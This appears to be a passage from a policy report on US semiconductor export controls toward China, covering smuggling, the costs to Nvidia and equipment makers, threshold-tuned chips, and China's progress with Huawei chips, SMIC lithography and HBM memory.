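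Privacy depends mostly on who keeps the records. A government might not want Washington to hold a list of its data centres, even if the list gave their locations only to within a few hundred kilometres. Trust is a harder problem than privacy. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Chinese rivals could use a legal requirement for tracking to frighten buyers in other countries. Congress could ease part of this fear by banning remote shutdown in the same law, but buyers would still have to believe that a later Congress would not lift the ban.

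### The first weeks of the remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule disrupted business before any licence deadline arrived. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers in those countries that they could not deliver servers already on order, and some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

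Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) reports that banks suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance. One cloud executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*, 2026). By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It is too early to treat that total as a loss, because the delayed deals may resume once operators have licences.

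Rental prices moved less. The hourly price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Operators losing Chinese customers may have cut prices to attract others, but the period began before the rule, and a few weeks of data from one index is weak evidence.

Chinese developers expect more serious effects. People familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article adds that the rule could push the next flagship model from Moonshot's rival Z.AI into 2027. Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. The Information's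 *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also blames both the rule and these protections, so a later slowdown in Chinese releases would not by itself show that the rule worked.

### Does leakage defeat the controls?

Leakage has clearly weakened the controls. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling gave China about 50% more computing power than it would otherwise have had. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power.

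But China would probably have bought far more chips without the controls. In the six months to May 2026, companies sought licences to sell it 3.4 million chips, about five times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Some of those requests may have been inflated or duplicated, but the difference is large enough to suggest that smugglers met only a small part of the demand. Moonshot's warning also suggests that Chinese companies could not easily replace rented chips with smuggled ones.

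Smuggling should also raise costs, since buyers have to pay intermediaries, do without the manufacturer's support and risk never receiving the chips, but it is less clear by how much. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, an average of about $30,000 each. That is close to the normal price of an H100, although the models they bought can't be identified from the average.

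Purchases of that size are almost impossible to stop, so the controls are unlikely to keep a few dozen chips from a weapons laboratory. They are more likely to limit a company that wants tens of thousands, because it needs a large building, a lot of electricity and usually a lender, all of which leave records. Bloomberg found the rack in Shanghai because someone had used it to borrow money.

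## What have the controls cost chip and equipment companies, and how have they adapted?

Since 2023, the AI boom has made it fairly easy for companies to find other customers when BIS blocks a sale to China, so the largest have grown quickly despite the controls. Nvidia lost billions of dollars on chips it had designed for China, yet its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. The main equipment makers sold more to China in 2024 than ever before. It is harder to estimate what these companies would have earned without the controls, or to predict whether lost sales will eventually weaken their research.

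### How a lost sale can cut research

A chip company spends much of its money before it sells anything. Designing a new AI chip costs the same whether the company sells one million or ten million, so sales in China help pay for products it sells everywhere. The worst case in CSIS's *Collateral Damage* is a "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, weaker products and then even lower revenue.

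How much revenue a company loses depends on what else it can do with its output:

share of revenue lost = China's share of sales × the part that cannot be resold elsewhere

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of chips a year, 20% of them in China. Production costs 30% of sales, and research, design and administration cost another $4 billion however much it sells. If it loses the Chinese market while its factories have idle capacity, it loses 20% of its revenue, because its other customers already have all the chips they want. If chips are so scarce that every one has another buyer, it loses no revenue.

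| $ billion a year | With China | Without China, idle capacity | Without China, every chip has another buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Production costs | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Fixed costs, including research | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Profit | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

If the unused capacity sits idle, a 20% fall in sales cuts profit by 47%, because fixed costs stay the same. The company could accept the lower profit to protect its research, or cut $1.4 billion from fixed costs to keep its profit up. Most of the dispute over the controls' effect on innovation is about which option companies choose and how often they face this choice.

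Huawei accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, the year before American rules ended that business. TSMC's revenue still grew strongly in 2020 and 2021, because a worldwide chip shortage meant that other customers wanted the capacity. The same rules would have cost TSMC far more in a slump, so the cost of a control can depend heavily on demand for chips at the time.

### What happened when BIS listed a supplier's customers

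The most careful measurement comes from economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025) examines what happened to American companies after BIS restricted their Chinese customers. The economists took the names of 732 Chinese organisations from the Entity List and two related lists, one of military users and one of buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not verify. They then used a commercial database of supply relationships to find the American companies that sold to these organisations.

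Their share-price sample covers 156 suppliers and 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed a supplier's customer. For each occasion, they estimated how the supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market and measured how far the actual move differed. To study sales and jobs, they compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China that were in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before the listing to three years after.

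| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price over 20 days | Down 2.5% |
| Market value | Down $857 million on average, $130 billion in total |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The suppliers also borrowed less from banks, at higher interest rates and for shorter periods. Within three years, they had not replaced their lost customers with new ones in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries. In the formula's terms, they could resell little of what they had sold to China.

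The $130 billion figure is the average loss multiplied by 156 suppliers. It reflects investors' expectations over a few weeks, not lost cash. It is also imprecise, because Crosignani and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 3.8% for the fall in share prices from ten days before a listing to two days after. For these companies combined, that would be a loss of very roughly $80 billion to $200 billion in value.

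*Collateral Damage* mistakenly attributes the $130 billion to the AI chip controls of October 2022. The figure comes from listings over 12 years, mostly of customers in telecommunications, transport and electronics. A listing can end nearly all of a supplier's business with one customer, while a limit on chip performance applies to every customer in China but lets the supplier keep selling slower products. The results are therefore good evidence that losing Chinese customers can hurt American companies, but they cannot show how much the AI chip limits cost Nvidia.

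Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024) interprets the unchanged capital spending as a sign that listings reduce short-term profit more than long-term investment opportunities. But capital spending pays for buildings and machines, and a chip designer's most important investment is in its engineers.

### A model of losing the whole Chinese market

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours keeping chip controls to a minimum, estimated a much larger loss in November 2025. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* models what would happen if American chip companies could sell nothing at all to China. Its main results follow from a few multiplications:

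$630.5 billion (world chip sales in 2024) × 24% (China's share) × 50.7% (American companies' share of China) ≈ $77 billion of lost revenue

$77 billion × 17.7% (the share of revenue that American chip companies spend on research) ≈ $14 billion less research

ITIF estimated the job losses by dividing the lost revenue by the industry's revenue per employee, about $920,000, which gave just over 80,000 jobs. It then assumed that each of these jobs supports 5.7 others in the American economy.

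| Scenario | Revenue lost | Research lost | Chip industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List restrictions | $8 billion | About $1 billion | Over 8,000 |
| A quarter of Chinese sales lost | $19 billion | About $3 billion | About 20,000 |
| Half of Chinese sales lost | $38 billion | About $7 billion | Over 40,000 |
| Full decoupling | $77 billion | About $14 billion | Over 80,000 |

ITIF says that full decoupling is hypothetical and that the actual controls are much narrower. Even the smaller scenarios assume that companies can resell none of what they would have sold to China, and that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. The model therefore estimates companies' exposure if nobody adapts, which is useful as an upper limit for the first year but not as a forecast.

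It also assumes that foreign rivals take over all the lost sales and that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them, although the real controls rely heavily on that rule. For simplicity, ITIF gives American companies the same share of China's market for every kind of chip. This produces some odd results, such as a loss of $20 billion in memory sales in China, when Micron, the largest American memory maker, had worldwide revenue of about $25 billion in its 2024 fiscal year.

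### Research spending after 2022

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers the 30 American and allied companies that made up a leading index of chip shares in September 2024. It sorts them by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected them, then compares what they spent on research in the two years before and after each set of rules.

| | Companies affected | Companies not affected |
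|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | Up about 30% | Up about 30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | Up 21% | Up 12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | Up 68% | Up 27% |

It was too early to use patent counts to measure how the 2022 controls affected innovation, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months. CSIS found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation, and it found no manager who had told investors that they did.

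The controls did not necessarily cause the extra research. BIS restricted the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Demand for both soared after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few weeks after the rules, so the affected companies were bound to do well. CSIS offers this demand as one explanation, along with government subsidies, the companies' strong market positions and their continuing work with the best American and Taiwanese customers. The choice of companies may also make the results look too good, since a company that had shrunk badly by 2024 could have dropped out of the index.

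The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Crosignani and colleagues compared companies that lost particular customers with similar companies that did not, mostly before the AI boom. ITIF assumed a loss many times larger, with no other buyers to replace the lost sales. CSIS measured total research spending during a boom, when there were many other buyers. Even after rising by 68%, research spending may be lower than it would have been with Chinese sales, and none of the studies can rule that out. But the growth is evidence against the "death spiral", in which research spending would shrink.

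Nvidia's accounts also suggest that losing sales in China has not reduced its research. Nvidia reports that its quarterly operating expenses, most of which are research, rose from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion in the year to the October 2026 quarter. In that quarter it also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. A company with that much spare cash is unlikely to drop a promising chip design because it lost sales in China. The argument that lost sales reduce research is more plausible for a smaller toolmaker with a large Chinese business and few other customers.

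### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's annual report, in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, gives revenue by where customers have their headquarters.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

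Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in fiscal 2025, when the company could still sell the H20 without a licence. The next year it fell by $5.4 billion, while Nvidia's total revenue rose by $85.4 billion. The Chinese figures include Hong Kong and cover all of Nvidia's products, including graphics cards for games and chips that Chinese companies bought for use elsewhere. Nvidia originally reported its fiscal 2025 revenue by billing address, which put China at about $17.1 billion, roughly $8 billion less than the later figure. The difference suggests that Chinese companies were placing large orders through offices or partners abroad, a business that the November 2026 remote-access rule now threatens.

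The H20 caused Nvidia's largest identifiable loss. In the quarter when BIS imposed the licence requirement, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s but could not ship another $2.5 billion, as The Decoder reported. It also wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and orders, a little less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected, because it could reuse some of the materials. Without the restrictions, its profit margin before operating expenses would have been 71.3% instead of 61.0%. On revenue of $44.1 billion, that gap is almost exactly the write-off:

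(71.3% − 61.0%) × $44.1 billion ≈ $4.5 billion

Nvidia expected to lose another $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. It sold about $650 million worth to one customer outside China, which let it recover $180 million of the write-off (Fortune, 2025). The sale equaled about 8% of the expected loss, so a chip made for China turned out to be hard to sell elsewhere. Total revenue still rose to $46.7 billion because customers were buying all the newer Blackwell chips Nvidia could supply.

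The licences that Washington then granted made little difference at first. By late October 2025 Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under them, according to Game Industry Library. That month Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. This was roughly right for new sales inside China, but it excluded chips that Chinese companies were using in other countries.

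Nvidia's sales to China recovered briefly with the H200. In the quarter to October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there, or 2.1% of its $115.8 billion revenue. Total revenue had grown by $19.6 billion since the previous quarter, eight times the value of its Chinese sales, so Nvidia could stop the shipments in November without much harm to its current results.

Nvidia's possible losses are much larger. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang suggested in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion that year if Nvidia could sell competitive products there. That is about $30 billion more than the $19.7 billion Nvidia earned from Chinese customers in the fiscal year that nearly matches 2025, a gap equal to 14% of its revenue that year. Huang had good reason to choose a high figure. The estimate also needs the same adjustment as the invented company's sales, because TSMC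 was already struggling to make enough of Nvidia's best chips, and many of those sent to China would have come out of other customers' orders.

Unsold stock remains a risk. Reuters reported in November, according to AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion. That is far more than the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the latest quarter, so it is unclear who owns the chips or would bear any loss. H200s should be easier to resell than H20s because customers outside China also use them.

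AMD had the same problem on a smaller scale. It wrote off about $800 million in 2025 after BIS restricted its MI308 chip, and expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue that year.

### Equipment makers and the rush to buy

After BIS announced its October 2022 rules, the three largest American equipment makers warned investors that they would lose revenue in China. Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in its next fiscal year, Lam Research $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA $600 million to $900 million. But the companies' reports show that China's share of their business then rose sharply. ASML's figures cover only new machines, and the other companies' fiscal years end in different months.

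| Company | Before the rush | At the peak | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% (2022) | 41% (2024) | 33% (2025) |
| Tokyo Electron | About 24% (to March 2023) | 44% (to March 2024) | About 41% (to March 2025) |
| Applied Materials | 27% (to October 2023) | 37% (to October 2024) | 30% (to October 2025) |
| Lam Research | 26% (to June 2023) | 42% (to June 2024) | 34% (to June 2025) |
| KLA | 27% (to June 2023) | 43% (to June 2024) | 33% (to June 2025) |

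The House select committee on China calculated in October 2025 that these five companies had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of their combined sales. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, put China's total spending on chipmaking equipment at $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024.

Fear of future rules explains part of the increase. Washington can block an order much more easily than it can take away a machine that a Chinese factory already owns, so each warning of tighter controls gave factories a reason to buy early. For example, the Dutch government announced its plans for export controls in March 2023. The rules took effect in September, but ASML could use some existing licences until the end of the year. In November, Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines were about ten times as high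 as a year earlier.

Besides stockpiling, Chinese companies were buying equipment for the many factories they were building, with government support, to make older kinds of chips. Most of that equipment needed no licence. ASML said it was also catching up on old Chinese orders. It had been able to fill fewer than half of them in the previous two years, and some customers elsewhere had postponed deliveries in 2023. The Chinese orders helped toolmakers through what would otherwise have been a weak year.

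Early buying delays a control's cost to the seller, because some 2024 sales would otherwise have come in 2025 or 2026. It also weakens the control. The MATCH Act's diplomatic deadline could give Chinese factories months to order machines before a ban, unless officials refuse licences in the meantime.

Toolmakers have so far coped with the fall in China's share of their sales after 2024. Applied Materials' revenue rose by 53% to $10.41 billion in the quarter to October 2026, amid strong demand from companies building AI chips and memory, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Toolmakers may find another restriction harder to absorb once those customers have finished expanding.

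A single rule can be costly even in a good year. Applied Materials estimated that the Affiliates Rule would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by $600 million, about 2% of the previous year's sales, and Lam expected a similar loss. The rule's suspension in November 2025, within weeks of these estimates, removed most of the expected loss.

### Chips made to fit the limits

Nvidia has repeatedly answered new rules by selling China a version of an existing chip with some of its capacity switched off.

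| Rule | What BIS limited | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips that combined high calculation speed with fast connections to other chips | A800 and H800, with connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second |
| October 2023 | Calculation speed and performance density | H20 for data centres and RTX 4090D for games, with slower calculation |
| April 2025 letter | Memory bandwidth and connections | RTX Pro 6000D, with ordinary graphics memory |

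The 2022 limit covered a chip only if its connections reached 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia slowed the H100's connections and left its main calculation speed for AI unchanged. The resulting chip, the H800, would score the same TPP as the H100, 15,832. The slower connections matter when thousands of chips train a model together, but engineers can partly make up for them with careful programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and limited calculation speed directly.

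The RTX 4090D was a much smaller change. The original RTX 4090 does about 661 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia switched off 11% of its processing cores:

5,285 × 0.89 ≈ 4,700

That put the new card just below the 4,800 threshold. Gamers would hardly notice the difference, and buyers who wanted the card for AI would lose only a tenth of its speed.

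A company that sells a chip just below a published threshold is obeying the rule, because the government sets the threshold to tell companies what they may sell. Critics still call such chips loopholes, and BIS has sometimes treated them that way by moving the limit. The criticism is fairer when the slowed-down chip still does what BIS wanted to prevent, as the H800 did.

Nvidia can make a slower version of an existing chip with little engineering work, but a new rule can then leave it with stock that few others want. Its April 2025 write-off was almost as large as the H20 sales it recorded that quarter. Chinese customers also have to accept a product that may become unavailable within a year. Reuters reported weak demand for the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025, shortly before Beijing told large technology companies to stop buying it. The January 2026 volume cap has since ruled out this kind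 of redesign for chips above the ordinary thresholds.

### Factories outside the United States

American equipment makers already produced much of their equipment in Asia before the 2022 rules. Lam opened a large factory in Penang, Malaysia, in 2021, and Applied Materials has long had a manufacturing centre in Singapore. Lower costs and nearby customers would be enough to explain these factories, so they do not prove that companies moved to escape the controls.

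Production abroad helps explain why American toolmakers report far more revenue from China than US export figures would suggest. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites an estimate by the research group Silverado Policy Accelerator that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China were worth $6.4 billion in 2022 and $5.9 billion in 2023. Yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together reported between $14 billion and $15 billion of Chinese revenue in their 2023 fiscal years. Some of that was for servicing, and the periods don't match exactly, but much of the equipment must have come from factories outside the United States. Export statistics alone therefore badly understate how much American toolmakers depend on China.

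Until December 2024, a machine made in Malaysia with little controlled American content could sometimes be shipped to a listed Chinese factory when the same machine made in California could not. BIS then extended its rules to foreign-made equipment and did not exempt Malaysia, Singapore or South Korea. American companies with factories in those countries lost the advantage of exporting from there rather than from the United States, while their Dutch and Japanese rivals kept the advantage of exporting from home.

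Companies can also be fined for getting the rules wrong. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had sent SMIC equipment without licences. It had shipped machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and sent them to China. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and the penalty was about twice that, the legal maximum.

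### Giving up lawful sales

Companies often give up more sales than the rules require. Crosignani and colleagues found that, after BIS listed one of a supplier's customers, the supplier ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. It also formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. Suppliers may have feared that other buyers would pass goods to the listed company, or that BIS would list those buyers next.

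This caution makes the controls block more sales than their text requires. That may suit the US government when the buyer is a front for a military laboratory, but when the buyer is an ordinary factory, the supplier loses revenue with no gain in security. Small companies probably give up more lawful sales than large ones, because a few hours of legal advice can cost more than the profit on a small order.

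The November 2026 rule gives companies new reasons to be cautious. Server makers reportedly stopped deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries before they knew which customers could get licences. A supplier that has to judge whether a data centre might later rent chips to a Chinese company may decide the sale isn't worth the risk.

Nvidia's halt of licensed Hopper shipments could be another case, though Beijing's import restrictions could explain it just as well. Harvey Jones, who became Nvidia's chair that month, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

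Compliance now also takes up more of senior managers' time. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia had created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia can easily afford this, but a similar team could cost a small maker of chip-testing equipment more than it earns from its Chinese business.

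### Lobbying and design-out

Chip and equipment companies lobby for different things. Nvidia has argued that it should be allowed to sell more chips because the United States benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. American toolmakers have also asked for controls on their Dutch and Japanese competitors, so that those competitors cannot take the sales American companies lose in China.

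Toolmakers worry most about design-out, in which a customer removes American equipment from its factories to escape American rules. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that unilateral controls have sped up this process in China, where buyers now doubt that American suppliers will be able to deliver and service their machines. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study and would benefit from its main recommendation, which is to limit further unilateral controls.

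There is independent support for part of the toolmakers' argument, that allied competitors pick up the orders they lose. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies earned more revenue after the listings, and that the increase was larger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States. The finding doesn't show how much design-out the controls have caused, because Beijing was already pressing its chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment before 2022. CSIS lists the extent of design-out caused by the controls as an open question in its study of innovation.

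Design-out could cost a supplier more than the first lost order. Engineers spend months adjusting a production line to a particular machine, so a chipmaker usually orders the same model when it expands. The supplier also earns money from parts and servicing for as long as the machine runs. If a Chinese factory installs a Japanese or Chinese etching tool instead of one from Lam, Lam may not win that business back for many years, even if BIS lifts the restriction.

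## Has China replaced the chips and equipment it cannot buy?

China makes usable AI chips but not enough of them, and it still depends on foreign lithography machines and memory. Critics often argue that the controls have backfired by pushing China to build its own industry. That argument combines three claims, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
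|---|---|
| The controls made Chinese companies try harder | Research at companies that lost foreign supplies, against research at similar companies that did not |
| The effort is succeeding | Chinese products against the foreign ones they replace, in quality and quantity |
| It would not have happened anyway | China's progress against its likely progress without the controls |

The last comparison is the hardest, because China was already building up its chip industry. After Beijing adopted its chip plan in 2014, Chinese capacity for older kinds of chips grew four times as fast as world demand, according to CSIS. Growth since 2022 is evidence against the controls only if it is faster than the earlier trend.

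### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The upper end of the uncertainty range is 6%.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
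| Leading chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Its speed at 4 bits (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Its memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |

The 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. That is still well above the 4,800 threshold in the US rules and more than three times the H20's TPP. China can therefore already make a chip that Nvidia would need a BIS licence to sell there, though not in the quantities Chinese companies want.

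Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's on performance per dollar than on speed. If Huawei's 950DT sells for $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The gap in calculation would matter less for answering users' questions than for training a model. Huawei also links far more chips together than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a system planned for late 2026, but its software is less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia's chips.

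*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that favours keeping the controls, reached a similar result with more generous assumptions. It assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and calculated that the total computing power of those chips would still fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. Huawei has since sped up its plans. The state-run Global Times reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*).

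These figures are compatible with the forecast that Chinese suppliers would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. American licensing and Beijing's own import restrictions keep most Nvidia chips out of that market, so Chinese companies can do this with a fairly small output.

### What SMIC can print without the best machines

SMIC makes Huawei's processors with DUV immersion machines, because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet ones. The finest line a machine can print in one pass depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers:

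finest line ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ aperture

DUV immersion: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

Extreme ultraviolet: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

SMIC can print lines finer than 43 nanometres by splitting one pattern across several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so costs and faults rise.

SMIC's newest process, N+3, is a good result for this method. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) explains that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as a TSMC process from around 2020, but does not match the speed or efficiency of modern processes. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's next generation of chips. It expects this gap to last through 2030 because it thinks Chinese lithography machines good enough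 to close it are unlikely before then.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work, but Huawei's designs offer a clue. Its 2025 chip had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. Smaller dies waste less silicon, because each is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. With defects spread evenly, the yield for other sizes is:

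yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

That gives a yield of 18% for the older, larger AI die and 35% for the newer, smaller one. A standard wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories print chips, would hold about 14 good dies of the older type or 50 of the newer. Real yields may be higher, since a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

Even 50 good dies per wafer would probably be enough for Huawei. It needs about 2.1 million dies for the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026, which would take some 43,000 wafers at that yield. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so the 950s would use about 6% of a year's capacity. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), who want tighter controls on China's several hundred DUV machines, likewise conclude in *The Lithography Loophole* that these machines can print millions of high-end dies this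 year.

Other designers seem to be worse off. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Both views could be right if Huawei's AI and phone chips have priority, or SemiAnalysis may have overestimated SMIC's capacity.

SMIC has reported record revenue, but this is weak evidence of how many advanced processors it makes. In the second quarter of 2026 it used 93.7% of its capacity and told customers to expect higher prices (James (2026), *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter its revenue reached $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China (Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). But the AI-related products that its co-chief executive singled out were power, memory and controller chips, which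 mostly use older processes.

### Memory is the tightest shortage

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By the time BIS restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that few of Huawei's chips this year rely on Chinese HBM.

| Ascend chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
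|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The figure of 240,000 may be too high. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was planning to start only limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, by the end of December, according to a Reuters report from 28 October relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the supplier. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would be about 3.3% of Nvidia's instead of 3.8%.

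CXMT makes ordinary memory well enough to have 10% of the world market by revenue. HBM is harder because a single fault can ruin a whole stack. Suppose a stack has eight layers and works only if every layer does. The yield for the stack is then the yield for one layer multiplied by itself eight times:

0.955^8 ≈ 69%

0.85^8 ≈ 27%

A difference of about ten percentage points per layer is enough to produce the gap Popa reports between SK Hynix, at around 70%, and CXMT, at 20% to 30%. CXMT's samples also performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Chinese companies have been paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

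CXMT's supply should grow quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, because its processors are improving faster. Multiplying the two gives the total gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that relies on Chinese HBM:

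2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times

The memory shortage should therefore ease before the lithography problem does. Smuggling memory could not close the gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. The export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines it needs. Huawei has already made a stacked phone chip, but an AI chip gives off far more heat, and its larger dies are more likely to have defects. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

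### How much equipment is Chinese

Chinese toolmakers had at most about a quarter of their home market in 2024, judging by foreign sales. Subtracting the sales of ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three big American toolmakers from China's total spending leaves:

($49.6 billion − $38 billion) ÷ $49.6 billion ≈ 23%

The remaining 23% also includes smaller foreign suppliers, so the Chinese share was probably lower. The two totals may not cover the same goods and services, however. The Chinese share has probably risen since then. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies.

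China's progress in replacing foreign equipment varies widely by type of machine, which an average share doesn't show. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may work more slowly and their makers could not replace all the foreign ones quickly. Lithography is much further behind, and ChinaTalk thinks China's advanced chipmaking might end for some years if ASML's machines there stopped working. A factory could buy 80% of its equipment from Chinese suppliers and still need ASML's machines to print chips.

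### Did the controls make Chinese companies innovate more?

In 2024 CEPA, a Washington think tank, described a widely noticed study of US controls on dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) from 2007 to 2019. American and Chinese finance researchers concluded that the controls led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". CEPA does not explain how the researchers measured quality or which companies they used for comparison, so its account is weak evidence by itself. The study period also ends before the AI chip controls began.

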